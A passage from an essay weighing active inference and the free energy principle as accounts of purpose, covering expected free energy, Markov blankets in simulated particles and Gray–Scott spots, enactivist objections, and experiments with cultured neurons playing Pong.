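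Another reply starts from physics. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) derives expected free energy as an upper bound on the surprisal of a system's own future state. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, argues that if classical mechanics describes an organism's own motion well enough, the organism's most likely path minimizes expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues knew of a similar earlier argument and thought it moved the problem, because it starts from a different free energy that then has to be motivated. A theorem about most likely paths also describes the rat only as if it were minimizing expected free energy. Comparing plans by computing G would be one special mechanism for following such a path.

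Engineers can still use expected free energy despite this criticism. Millidge and colleagues don't object to its use, and they encourage people to try other objectives alongside it. The criticism matters more for the thesis about purpose, because if curiosity doesn't follow from minimizing free energy, then the agent's preference for information is one more goal that the modeller has given it, like its preference for food.

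### Reward maximization and control as inference

Engineers had other ways to treat planning as a problem of probability, including control as inference. This approach leaves the model of the world unchanged and adds a yes-or-no variable at each step for whether the agent acted optimally. A greater reward makes a "yes" more probable. The agent then assumes that every answer is yes and infers which actions it must have taken. Active inference instead puts the goal into the model's predictions about observations, which Millidge and colleagues identify as the main difference between the two approaches.

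Control as inference therefore gets the benefits of probabilistic planning without a forecast that also encodes preferences. Its objective favours varied actions, which produces some exploration, but this exploration isn't directed towards information. If information were useless, a rat planning this way would visit the cue no more often than an empty arm with the same reward, whereas a rat minimising expected free energy would go to the cue first.

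The relation to reward maximization is more exact. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) multiplied every reward by a number β, which sets how strongly the agent wants it, then turned the results into preferences with the same exponential formula that converts utilities into probabilities. If β is 10 and the rewards are those of the T-maze, reading the cue first is worth 20 nats in preference but still only 0.69 in information. As β grows without limit, the agent cares only about the states with the most reward, and the rest of G only breaks ties. Among equally rewarding plans, the agent picks those that keep more future states open and whose observations are most informative about those states.

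In that limit, active inference finds the plans with the most reward, provided the agent knows how its actions change the world and infers hidden states exactly. Even then, the standard scheme is guaranteed to act optimally only when it plans a single step ahead. It evaluates whole sequences of actions, including ones the agent would abandon after seeing what happened, so it doesn't account for the value of going to the cue and then wherever it points. The recursive scheme of *Sophisticated Inference* is optimal over any finite number of steps because it assumes the agent will choose well later.

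This result shows that reward maximization is a special case of active inference, but it is the case in which active inference adds least. One could also start with a reward maximizer that tracks its beliefs, give it a bonus for information and arrive at much the same agent. Da Costa and colleagues treat the choice between reward maximization and active inference as an empirical question, and they point to evidence that people explore at random, explore with a purpose and keep their options open. That evidence counts against pure reward maximization but doesn't show which of the richer theories is correct.

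### An agent that keeps its options open

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) proposed an agent with neither rewards nor preferred observations, which tries to make its future paths as varied as possible. In the simplest case, with predictable moves and no discounting of the future, the value of a state is

V(s) = ln Σ exp(V(s′)),

where the sum runs over the available actions and s′ is the state to which each one leads. This simply counts paths. In the T-maze, staying at the centre leaves four possible second moves, and so does going to the cue. Entering an upper arm leaves only one, since the rat cannot get out. There are ten two-move paths in all, and the agent picks among them evenly. It stays put 40 per cent of the time, goes to the cue 40 per cent of the time and enters each upper arm 10 per cent of the time. The cue attracts it only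 because the door stays open.

If the agent looked only one move ahead, it would choose each of the four locations equally often. When it looks two moves ahead, it chooses dead ends less often. Kiefer suggests that looking further ahead makes such agents appear goal-directed, because it keeps them from acting as randomly as possible at every step.

The effect was stronger in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid, which had two food sources. The agent that maximizes variety roamed between them when it had more than about 15 of a possible 30 units of energy. With less, it moved much less randomly and headed for food. An observer would naturally say that it was hungry, yet nothing in its design marks food as preferred. This is a problem for the claim that acting for an end consists in pursuing preferred observations, unless the rule that the agent can't move without energy counts as a preference.

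The active inference agent also behaved less randomly as its energy fell, so this pattern does not distinguish it from the agent without preferences, but how widely they moved does. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote varied how strictly the active inference agent followed its scores. As it became stricter it lived longer, but it also settled near one food source, and the spread of its positions fell from 2.7 nats to 0.7. (Visiting all 25 squares equally would give 3.2.) No setting gave it both the long life and the wide range of the agent without preferences. They did not vary the preferences themselves, and a modeller who added a preference for distant squares might remove the difference. Still, when the preferences are stated in advance, the two agents show a definite difference in behaviour that someone could look for in an animal.

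They also tested an agent that seeks empowerment, meaning the greatest influence over its future observations. This agent also stayed near one food source, but it looked only five moves ahead and the sources were eight moves apart. It could not have taken the second source into account, so the result is little evidence for or against empowerment.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote replaced the tree search of *Sophisticated Inference* with a calculation done in advance, which scored every combination of position, energy and belief. All the active inference agents in this grid then looked up each move in the resulting table instead of searching through plans as they moved. This table is a policy in the usual machine-learning sense, a rule that maps observations to actions, although active inference papers often use the word to mean a plan. The 2016 rat could learn a similar rule, a habit, by observing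 its own goal-directed behaviour.

A rat that searches and a rat with a complete table can make identical moves in the T-maze, and the same expected free energies describe both. But they behave differently when the world changes. If an experimenter poisoned the food and the searching rat learned of it, that rat could revise its preference and form a new plan before its next move. The other rat would keep following its table until something recalculated the entries.

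## Simulated particles and chemical spots: does a boundary make an agent?

In the T-maze, the modeller decided which variables belonged to the rat and which to the maze. Friston intends the free energy principle to cover things that nobody designed, such as cells, so the theory needs a way to define the boundary between a thing and its surroundings. It uses the Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. Some writers treat anything with a Markov blanket as an agent of some kind, which would put agents almost everywhere.

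### What a blanket is

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 to simplify reasoning about probabilities. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues explain the idea with a burglar alarm in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). A burglar or a cat can cause movement, and movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. If it rings, a neighbour called John may phone the owner, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when there is no alarm. The alarm and the tinnitus are the Markov blanket of John's call, because someone who knows the state of both can't predict the call any better by learning that there is a burglar.

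In a network like this, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The last group is included because, if the alarm has rung, learning that there was a power surge makes movement less likely, even though neither influences the other. The surge therefore belongs in the blanket of movement.

Write μ for the internal states of a system, η for the external states and b for the blanket. The definition is then

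p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

For a given state of the blanket, learning about the inside doesn't change the probabilities for the outside.

Friston also divides the blanket into sensory and active states. Sensory states transmit the influence of external states inward, and internal states do not influence them directly. Active states transmit the influence of internal states outward, and external states do not influence them directly. In a cell, he identifies the surface with the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it with the active states.

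### A soup of 128 particles

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) tried to show that such boundaries form by themselves. He simulated 128 particles, each with a position, a velocity and three chemical quantities that varied chaotically. Particles repelled one another strongly at close range, and those in similar chemical states also attracted one another weakly. A pull towards the centre kept the particles together. Each particle's chemistry responded only to particles within a fixed short distance. Friston picked a third of the particles at random and prevented them from influencing the chemistry of others.

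After 2,048 simulated seconds, the particles had gathered into a jostling blob. Friston listed which particles had come close enough to interact during the last 256 seconds. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and worked out their blanket from the list, using Pearl's rule about causes and effects. The eight sat close together, and the blanket particles surrounded them like a membrane.

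He then tested whether the inside carried information about the outside by using the chemistry of the eight particles to predict the movements of the 82 external ones. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time. Five of the external particles were more predictable than any in the reversed data, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tries. The most predictable particle was the one furthest from the inside. Friston also stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours' chemistry, and in each case the structure broke up.

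These results are weaker evidence of lifelike behaviour than they seem. Bruineberg and colleagues find it unsurprising that a dense crowd of particles with short-range forces has other particles around its core. They also ask why Friston built the network from chemical influences alone, when the particles also push on one another, and note that a different threshold for interaction would have produced a different network. The prediction test detects a correlation across the boundary. Friston compares this correlation to Christiaan Huygens's pendulum clocks, which fell into step because each slightly shook the beam supporting both. Each clock's swing predicts the other's very well, but few people would say the clocks perceive each other. Nonliving things can also break up when damaged, as a stone arch does when its keystone is removed.

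### From a boundary to beliefs

The simulation illustrates a more general argument. Friston argues that if forces are short-range, so that distant things cannot influence each other directly, whatever lies between them forms a blanket. He also assumes that the system has settled into a steady state, in which the long-run probability of each configuration no longer changes. Its internal and active states then tend to change in ways that reduce surprise, although they respond only to the blanket and to each other.

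This struck Friston because the external states helped to shape the landscape. The internal states move as if they knew where they were in relation to things they cannot detect directly. Each blanket state corresponds to an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states, so an observer can pair the two and interpret the internal state as a belief about the outside.

A stone shows how little this requires. Suppose that whenever its surface is 10 degrees warmer than usual, its core is on average 5 degrees warmer and the surrounding air 8 degrees warmer, and that the same proportions hold at other temperatures. Then

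average air temperature = 1.6 × average core temperature,

with both measured from their usual values. If the surface also screens the core from the air, an observer can read a "belief" about the weather off the temperature of the core. Nothing in the stone multiplies by 1.6. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accept the general conclusion. Any "thing" that reaches the right kind of steady state, they write, can be construed as performing "an elemental sort of Bayesian inference".

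### Stones, pendulums and candles

If belief requires only that, agency may require little more. In a 2018 paper quoted by Bruineberg and colleagues, Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and others say that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary or sophisticated "agent" that optimizes the evidence for its own existence. López-Díaz and Gershenson object in *A Matter of Time* (2026) that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have steady-state descriptions. They argue that if an observer can ascribe agency wherever there is a preferred state, the concept no longer distinguishes goals that a system generates from functions that somebody else gives it. Taylor made much the same complaint about the compass needle in 1950.

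Friston anticipated the problem in *Life as we know it*, which grants that the universe probably contains uncountably many blankets and asks whether lifelike behaviour is therefore everywhere. He tentatively answered that the blankets of living things have unusually low entropy, meaning their states vary little, but he pointed out that a petrified stone also has low entropy. The criterion he added in response, that organisms move around while returning to a limited set of states, also fits a pendulum.

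He excluded candle flames for a different reason. The arrangement of a blanket must change slowly compared with the states it separates, but gas streaming off a flame destroys any pattern of interactions among its molecules almost at once. A cell also replaces the molecules of its membrane, but much more slowly, so the exclusion depends on a difference in speed. Friston gave no threshold for that difference.

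### Gaps in the derivation

The argument from boundaries to beliefs also had technical faults. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found two definitions of a blanket in Friston's papers. One requires that the inside and the outside do not influence each other directly. The other requires that they are statistically independent at any moment, given the blanket's state at that moment. Neither definition implies the other, although they sound equivalent.

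The inside and outside of a system can be correlated given the boundary even if neither directly influences the other, because influence takes time. The inside responds to what the boundary was doing a moment ago, so it can hold information about the outside that the boundary has since lost. One counterexample by Biehl and colleagues has four variables, one each for the outside, the senses, action and the inside, with no direct influence between inside and outside. The correlation between inside and outside is 0.44, and it is still 0.15 after accounting for the senses and action, which form the blanket. In another system, the inside and outside do influence each other directly, but the coupling strengths happen to cancel, so the correlation given the blanket is zero.

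The step to Bayesian inference is also faulty. Friston argued that the internal and active states move downhill on surprise, and that the same motion can equally be described as moving downhill on free energy. The gap between the two quantities is the divergence of the system's beliefs from exactly Bayesian ones. For both descriptions to fit, this divergence must normally have no slope with respect to those states. Friston concluded that it must be at its minimum of zero, which would make the beliefs exactly Bayesian. But a divergence with no slope is only constant with respect to those states, and the constant can be above zero. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems in which the divergence is as large as one likes, and others in which no distribution of beliefs that depends only on the internal states makes the two descriptions agree.

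Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied that some of the criticisms were correct but that none undermined the principle. They restricted the principle to systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket, and conceded that early papers had not stated this restriction. They called the unbounded divergence unremarkable in itself, and relied on pairing each blanket state with the average internal state for it, as I did for the stone.

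Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different theory. It escapes their counterexamples, but it makes the role of the inside less clear. Someone who knows the stone's surface temperature can work out the average temperature of its core. If the blanket condition holds, they would learn nothing more about the air by measuring the actual core. The blanket therefore contains all the information that the inside was supposed to encode.

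The reply also defines a "thing" by stipulation as whatever has a Markov blanket, and *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* likewise describes blankets as variables that "we use to stipulatively individuate a system". Theorists can define terms this way, but then it isn't a discovery that things have blankets, and someone still has to find out whether a cell or a lizard has one. Simulations don't always help here. Those in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* start with parts that already have blankets and give them "beliefs" about how they influence one another.

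None of this affects the model of the rat in the T-maze, which assumes from the start that the agent minimizes free energy. Biehl and colleagues say their criticism does not apply to such models. They were criticizing the claim that agents of this kind arise wherever there is a boundary.

### How common are blankets?

Critics also doubt that many systems satisfy the blanket condition. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied linear systems with weak coupling and random noise. According to John Pearson's *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (2026), they showed that blankets do not arise in general and depend on many possible connections being missing.

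Vicente Raja and colleagues made a related argument in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021). They argue that the free energy principle can describe only systems that have a Markov blanket, and that some interesting systems have none, so the principle doesn't describe them. A published comment, *One person's modus ponens* (2022), accepts that the argument is valid but rejects a premise. It cites a result that the probability of finding a blanket between two parts of a system approaches 1 as the system gains dimensions. That result counts "soft" blankets, which leak a little, as measured by an index that is zero for a perfect blanket.

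Soft blankets preserve the principle's scope but make it less useful for picking out agents. If nearly every large system has a blanket, having one is no sign of purpose. According to Pearson, Raja and colleagues also complained that a modeller who draws the boundary after seeing the dynamics can redescribe any system as making inferences.

Bruineberg and colleagues think the debate conflates two kinds of blanket. "Pearl blankets" belong to a model, like the contour lines on a map, while "Friston blankets" are supposed to be boundaries in the world, like the edge of a lake. Pearl defined his blankets for networks without loops, whereas particles in the soup influence one another in both directions. Using a Pearl blanket to simplify a calculation in neuroscience is uncontroversial, but it would not settle where an animal's mind ends. A Friston blanket might, but only with further assumptions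 about how the model relates to the animal.

This distinction leads to two research programmes. In what Bruineberg and colleagues call "inference with a model", scientists use blankets as tools for describing a system, or look for a model that an animal itself uses. In "inference within a model", the physical system is itself the model, and a literal blanket marks its edge. Bruineberg and colleagues are right that the first programme's success in neuroscience is no evidence for the second. Still, an experimenter can measure both sides of a boundary in the world to check the claim that it screens the inside from the outside.

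### A test on spots that divide

Pearson carried out such a check on a simulated chemical system called the Gray–Scott model. One molecule of a substrate and two of an activator react to make three molecules of activator. With u and v for their concentrations, the equations are

∂u/∂t = D_u∇²u − uv² + f(1 − u)
∂v/∂t = D_v∇²v + uv² − (f + k)v.

The first term in each equation describes diffusion and the second the reaction. The remaining terms feed in fresh substrate and remove both chemicals. In 1993 Pearson showed that this chemistry produces spots of activator that grow, stretch and divide. When crowded, they compete for substrate, and some die. The spots have edges, exchange material with their surroundings and reproduce, so they are good candidates for systems with blankets.

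Pearson simulated a field of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, where a typical spot had a radius of about 21 pixels. A computer program outlined every spot in 500 snapshots of one long run, which gave about 96,000 spot instances. For each instance, Pearson averaged the activator concentration in the core and in a ring just outside the edge. He used flux, the net rate at which each chemical diffused across the edge, as the blanket. If flux were a blanket, then among spots with the same flux, the core concentration would not help predict the ring concentration.

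The measure was mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are independent and also detects relationships that a correlation would miss:

| What the observer knows about the boundary | Core–ring dependence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flux of both chemicals | 0.130 |
| Concentration of both chemicals | 0.061 |

For two normally distributed variables, these values would correspond to correlations of about 0.37, 0.48 and 0.34. Flux made the dependence 73 per cent stronger, and boundary concentration removed only about a fifth of it. Flux also raised the dependence in a separate set of 1,000 shorter runs and when Pearson outlined the spots by a different method. However, it lowered the dependence among touching spots that the second method had to separate.

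Knowing the flux makes the concentrations inside and outside more dependent because flux is an effect of both. Suppose the two concentrations are independent and each is either 1 or 2 with equal probability. Flux depends on the difference between them. Half the time the flux is zero, so the concentrations must be equal and learning one also gives the other, a gain of 0.69 nats. Otherwise the flux already determines both values, and learning one adds nothing. The average dependence given flux is therefore 0.35 nats, up from zero. Statisticians call a common effect like this a collider. The burglar alarm is another example, since a power surge and a movement become related once we know that it rang.

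A defender of the theory could fairly say that flux was therefore a bad choice of blanket. Boundary concentration is a better one because the two sides could act through it, but it still leaves most of the dependence in place. Pearson then tried a thicker boundary, a band of the surrounding field, and measured the dependence between the core and the area beyond the band. As a control, he repeated this with discs of the same size where there were no spots.

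| Width of band (pixels) | Dependence for empty patches | Dependence for spots |
|---|---|---|
| No band, flux alone | 0.217 | 0.173 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.092 |
| 16 | −0.008 | 0.032 |
| 24 | −0.006 | 0.000 |

(The negative values are noise. The first row is higher than 0.130 because Pearson measured the outside slightly differently here.) A band about one spot radius thick screens a spot from the field beyond it, but a thinner band does the same for an empty patch. The screening comes from diffusion, which weakens the link between distant places whatever lies between them. The empty-patch control is the most useful part of the study, because without it the band might have seemed to save the theory.

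Pearson also computed a variational free energy for each spot. The hidden state was the concentration in the ring, the observation was the flux, and the "belief" was a prediction of that concentration from the core. Averaged over 689 divisions, this free energy rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as one might expect of an organism under strain. A simple measure of how far a spot's shape differed from the average, which involved no beliefs, also rose and fell in this way. The two curves had a correlation of 0.93, partly because both quantities vary with size.

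The free energy was almost exactly the surprise of the flux, so it measured how unusual a spot's flux was among all the spots. Pearson chose the ingredients and fitted them to the data. The equations for u and v contain no core, ring or prediction, and anyone could compute the same curve whether or not spots infer anything. A well-behaved free energy would be evidence of inference only if a system without inference would probably lack it.

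### What the spots leave open

The test covers one chemical system under one set of conditions, and the system's dynamics are deterministic, whereas Friston's construction assumes random fluctuations. Averaging the core and the ring does not explain the dependence between them, because discarding detail about two independent quantities cannot make them dependent. Simplifying the boundary might explain it. A real edge has a concentration at every point, but Pearson summarized it with two numbers, and a fuller description might have screened the core from the ring better.

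Pearson also looked at single instants, whereas Davoody Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, state the condition for whole histories: the path of the inside must be independent of the path of the outside, given the path of the blanket. The link between core and ring was about four times stronger in older spots than in the youngest third, a hint that history matters for the spots.

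The version with histories might well hold for the spots, but probably too easily. Influence in this system passes only between neighbouring points, so the complete history of almost any closed boundary a few points thick should separate its inside from its outside, whether it encloses a spot, half a spot or an empty patch. As with soft blankets, a strict condition excludes the spots, and a condition loose enough to include them also includes regions that nobody would call things.

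### Which particles have purposes?

Friston and his colleagues have since narrowed the claim. Davoody Beni and Friston agree that a blanket and a falling free energy are not enough for agency. One can describe a cup of tea cooling to room temperature as minimizing free energy, but the cup has no expectations about what will happen if it cools. They treat natural selection similarly, because it acts on the organisms that exist now without comparing the futures that different mutations would lead to. Following the biologist Ernst Mayr, they call such processes historical and contrast them with agentic ones, in which a system's model covers the consequences of actions it might take. Someone who adds cold milk to tea because it would otherwise burn their tongue is an agent in this sense.

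They connect this distinction to a classification of "particles", which here means anything with a blanket, including a person. Active states can influence internal states directly in ordinary particles but not in "strange" ones, where actions affect internal states only through the senses. One can then describe the internal states of a strange particle as inferring what the particle is doing, and as expecting it to act in ways that minimize expected free energy.

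This is an improvement, because it links purpose to planning and excludes tea. But the pattern of influences cannot be what separates purposeful systems from reactive ones. A thermostat's switch affects its comparator only by warming the room and so changing the thermometer reading. That looks like the pattern of a strange particle, yet Friston, Salvatori and colleagues class thermostats as merely reactive. The other requirement, a model of what would happen under alternative actions, is what separates the two. That is close to the "bright line" Friston and colleagues had drawn between reactive and sentient behaviour, and it has little to do with blankets. An old problem also remains, because a modeller can write down a model with alternative futures for a system that contains no such model. Davoody Beni and Friston themselves warn against treating features of these models as literal features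 of the system.

### Making one's own boundary

Enactivists hold that minds depend on bodies that produce and maintain themselves, and they think the narrowing leaves out this more basic requirement. A cell's metabolism builds and maintains its membrane, which keeps the metabolism going by holding its chemicals together. López-Díaz and Gershenson cite the philosopher Kathryn Nave's objection that the free energy mathematics cannot identify which systems produce their own boundaries. They also cite the related view of Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues that meaning arises within a self-producing organization. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, similarly base the norms of behaviour on the self-maintenance of autonomous systems.

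This explains why a stone has no goals of its own, however well its surface separates its core from its surroundings. Friston called the structure in his simulated soup self-creating because it fell apart when he interfered with it. But the particles existed before the structure formed and after it dispersed, whereas a cell's parts decay when the cell stops maintaining itself.

The chemical spots are a harder case. Activator disappears unless the reaction replaces it, and the reaction runs only where there is activator, so a spot survives by continually remaking itself. It also reproduces. López-Díaz and Gershenson would probably still exclude it, because they require a system to regenerate the constraints that make its processes possible. A spot's edge is only where the concentration drops, and it holds nothing in. The experimenter sets the reaction rates and supplies the substrate. This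 criterion is defensible, but enactivists need to say precisely what counts as a constraint, or candle flames will be as much of a problem for them as for Friston. López-Díaz and Gershenson acknowledge that enactivists have been weak on formal detail.

Self-production explains better than a blanket does why some states matter to a system. A cell whose membrane decays ceases to exist, whatever an observer prefers. But self-production does not explain how the cell avoids that outcome, and López-Díaz and Gershenson don't regard self-maintenance as enough for agency. They also require the system to anticipate possible futures and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly, much as Davoody Beni and Friston do. The free energy and enactivist accounts would still disagree about a robot that compares routes before it moves but never builds or repairs any part of itself. The robot could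 be a full agent on the free energy account, while an enactivist would say that its goals belong to whoever made it.

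## Neurons in a dish playing Pong: what an experiment can test

A culture of living neurons meets the enactivists' requirement better than a robot does, because its cells build and repair themselves. It also lets researchers state a prediction before they see the behaviour. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected such cultures to a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle moves up and down to hit a bouncing ball. They argued that active inference implies neurons will come to act in ways that keep their input predictable. They therefore predicted that a culture would learn to hit the ball if every miss brought unpredictable electrical stimulation. Kagan is chief scientific officer of the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, and Friston was a co-author.

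### The game and the scores

The cells came from the cortex of mouse embryos or from human stem cells, and a typical chip held nearly a million. Eight electrodes conveyed the ball's position relative to the paddle. The ball's height determined which electrode was used, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball came closer. Software compared the firing in two other areas of the chip and moved the paddle up if the first was more active and down if the second was. Kagan and colleagues fixed these areas in advance, so the cells had to adapt to an arbitrary arrangement.

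When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, random electrodes delivered stronger pulses at random times for four seconds. A four-second pause followed, and then the ball started moving again in a random direction.

Kagan and colleagues ran 399 sessions of 20 minutes and compared the first 5 minutes of each with the remaining 15. In the control sessions, the paddle followed random numbers, electrical noise from a chip without cells, or the firing of a live culture that received no stimulation. Only the cultures that received the game's signals improved. The human cells began worse than the cell-free controls, so part of their gain came from recovering from a poor start, but in the later period both kinds of culture had longer rallies than every control group. They seemed to learn the game again in each session.

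The improvement was small. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, a blog post, puts the average rally at 0.7 to 0.9 hits before learning and 1.0 to 1.1 afterwards. If a culture returns each ball with probability p, its average rally is

p / (1 − p) hits.

The cultures went from returning about 45% of balls to about 52%, which lengthens the average rally from 0.82 hits to 1.08. According to the post, the task also demands little, since a culture could play well by moving the paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below.

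Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, called the work robust but unsurprising in the Science Media Centre's expert reaction to the study (2022), since networks of neurons in the brain also adapt to their input. Steve Potter's group had already reported learning and goal-directed behaviour in cultured rat neurons in 2008, according to Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*. It is therefore easy to accept that the cultures learned something, but harder to explain why.

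### What were the neurons avoiding?

Kagan and colleagues think the cultures were avoiding unpredictability. But the stimulation after a miss also had twice the voltage of the stimulation after a hit, came at 5 pulses a second instead of 100, and lasted 40 times as long. Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan, told Scientific American that it was not yet clear whether predictability or some other aspect of the signals had made the difference.

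A rival explanation does not involve prediction. In 2001, Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom stimulated cultured neurons until a chosen group of cells gave the desired response, then switched the stimulation off. With repetition, the cultures produced the response sooner. Lana Sinapayen, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami later described a similar effect in simulated networks as "learning by stimulation avoidance". One possible mechanism is that stimulation keeps changing the connections between neurons until a pattern of firing happens to stop it, which leaves the connections that produced that pattern unchanged.

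If the random pulses after a miss scramble a culture's connections, the culture could drift towards connections that produce hits, with no model of the game, much as Ashby's homeostat found its stable arrangements. Kagan and colleagues similarly propose that the stimulation after a hit may stabilize connections and the stimulation after a miss may destabilize them. They regard this as a possible mechanism for minimizing free energy.

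A second experiment, with 486 sessions, gives some evidence on this. In its "silent" sessions, a miss stopped all stimulation for a while, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. In its "no feedback" sessions, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. Neither kind included the burst after a hit. Only cultures with the original feedback improved significantly during a session, but in the later period the silent cultures had longer rallies than the no-feedback cultures.

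If neurons learned whatever stops stimulation, the cultures that received silence after a miss should have learned to miss. They did slightly better than the cultures without feedback, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. The result also raises a difficulty for the free energy principle. Silence is as predictable as input can be, so a culture that sought only predictable input might also have learned to miss, as in the dark-room problem. Kagan and colleagues answer that the random restart made a miss less predictable overall than continued play.

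Kagan and colleagues also measured the entropy of the cultures' own firing, as a stand-in for average surprise. It rose after the random pulses, as they had predicted, but it was even higher after silence, which produced less learning. The pattern of learning therefore fits the entropy of the stimulation but not that of the firing. They acknowledge the mismatch and describe their results as supportive but not conclusive.

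A more careful rival would say that neurons avoid strong stimulation in particular. Further experiments could separate the three explanations:

| Feedback | If cultures avoid unpredictability | If they avoid all stimulation | If they avoid strong stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss: silence and a random restart (the silent sessions) | Learn to hit | Learn to miss | No change |
| Hit: fixed pattern. Miss: random pattern with the same voltage, rate and duration | Learn to hit | No change | No change |
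| Hit: weak random pulses. Miss: equally many strong pulses in a fixed pattern | Learn to miss | No change | Learn to hit |

The last design would be the most informative, because it sets the predictability of the input against its strength. But it would test active inference only if the researchers said beforehand what the cultures find surprising. Friston and colleagues seem willing to do so, since they write that a free energy theorist knows exactly what such a network finds aversive, namely surprise and unpredictability. Yet if the cultures learned to hit the ball, a modeller could then give them a strong prior for weak input, which would make strong pulses surprising however regular they were. Choosing a suitable prior also explained why a hungry animal leaves a dark room.

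### Predicting ninety sessions from ten

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, left less room for such adjustments. They sent pulses to cultured rat neurons through 32 electrodes. Once a second, two hidden sources, each on or off at random, determined which electrodes pulsed. Half of the electrodes copied the first source with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25, and the other half did the reverse, so a pulse from an electrode in the first group made it 87.5 per cent likely that the first source was on. The task resembles following one speaker in a noisy room. During 100 sessions, about 14 hours in all, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first source and others mainly to the second.

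Isomura and colleagues described each group of neurons with a standard network equation. If x is the strength of the group's response, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then once the response has settled

ln[x / (1 − x)] = weighted input + threshold term.

A Bayesian observer's belief that a source is on has the same form. If q is the probability the observer assigns to "on", then

ln[q / (1 − q)] = evidence from the pulses + prior log-odds.

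They match the two equations term by term. Synaptic strengths correspond to what the network has learned about the sources, and part of the firing threshold corresponds to its prior. A prior of 0.5 adds nothing to the log-odds, while 0.8 adds 1.39 and 0.2 subtracts 1.39.

This matching suggested an experiment with drugs. Bicuculline makes neurons more excitable, which should resemble a prior that sources are usually on, while diazepam makes them less excitable, which should resemble a prior that sources are usually off. In simulations, setting the prior probability that a source is on to either 0.8 or 0.2 disrupted learning, and both drugs likewise reduced the neurons' specialization.

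Next they fitted the model to the first 10 sessions and used it to predict the other 90 without further data. The error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4 per cent, and they report that the model predicted more than 80 per cent of the responses in the final session. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review, calls this the most direct evidence yet for Bayesian inference of this kind in cultured neurons.

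This is a much better test than fitting a generative model to a governor's known equation, because the neurons could have departed from the forecast. But the "observed" connection strengths were estimated with the same network model rather than measured directly from the synapses. An error of 4 per cent would also mean more if compared with the error of a cruder forecast, such as one that extended the trend of the first ten sessions.

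A larger difficulty is that the successful equations can be interpreted with or without free energy. A neuroscientist who had never heard of free energy could write down the same network, with the same rule for changing its connections, and make the same predictions. Isomura and colleagues prove the two descriptions equivalent for networks of this type, so no recording from such a network could be evidence for one over the other. They also cite a theorem that any system which minimizes a cost function under uncertainty can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference. The drug experiment can also be interpreted either way, because a change in excitability is a change in the network's threshold, which can be described as a prior but need not be.

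Free energy was useful for choosing the learning rule. Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that fire together, needs something to offset it and keep activity within bounds, and the free energy derivation specifies the balance. Simpler Hebbian rules correspond to biased priors and fail at this task. This result is useful for neuroscience but has little bearing on purpose, because the neurons couldn't affect the next pulse and so had no way to pursue a goal.

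### What "unfalsifiable" means

Isomura and colleagues call their study a validation of the free energy principle, but they concede that the principle can arguably describe any biological data, and that finding a matching generative model is therefore not enough to validate it. They base their claim on predicting unseen data instead. But if the prediction had failed, they could have blamed the network model or the estimated priors and kept the principle. Critics object to treating a model's success as support for the principle when its failure would never be treated as evidence against it.

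Defenders reply that mechanics has the same structure. In a 2018 interview, Friston compared the free energy principle to Hamilton's principle of stationary action and said that neither can be falsified. Hamilton's principle holds that a physical system follows a path that can be changed slightly with almost no effect on a quantity called the action. To predict how a pendulum moves, a physicist must also write down its kinetic and potential energy. If the prediction is wrong, the physicist looks for a mistake in this description of the pendulum, such as neglected air resistance.

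The philosopher Mel Andrews defends a similar position in *The Math Is Not the Territory* (2021). Andrews distinguishes a model's formal structure from its construal, the account of what its symbols stand for and how closely it should fit the world. On this view the free energy principle is only a structure, and demanding that it be falsifiable is a category error. Colombo and Wright, by contrast, find the principle's epistemic status unclear and ask how it relates to mechanistic explanations. The evidence about mechanism in the rat neurons came from a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which are involved in changing synapses. The drug reduced the neurons' specialization, a finding that would be just as informative without the free energy principle.

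The comparison with mechanics is fair, but it supports less than defenders want. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity allowed. Some looked for an unseen planet, but nobody found one. Einstein's general relativity later accounted for the discrepancy. Physicists kept Hamilton's principle, because they can derive Einstein's equations from it too, using a different action. But the discrepancy counted against Newton's theory, and physicists credit general relativity, not Hamilton's principle, with explaining it.

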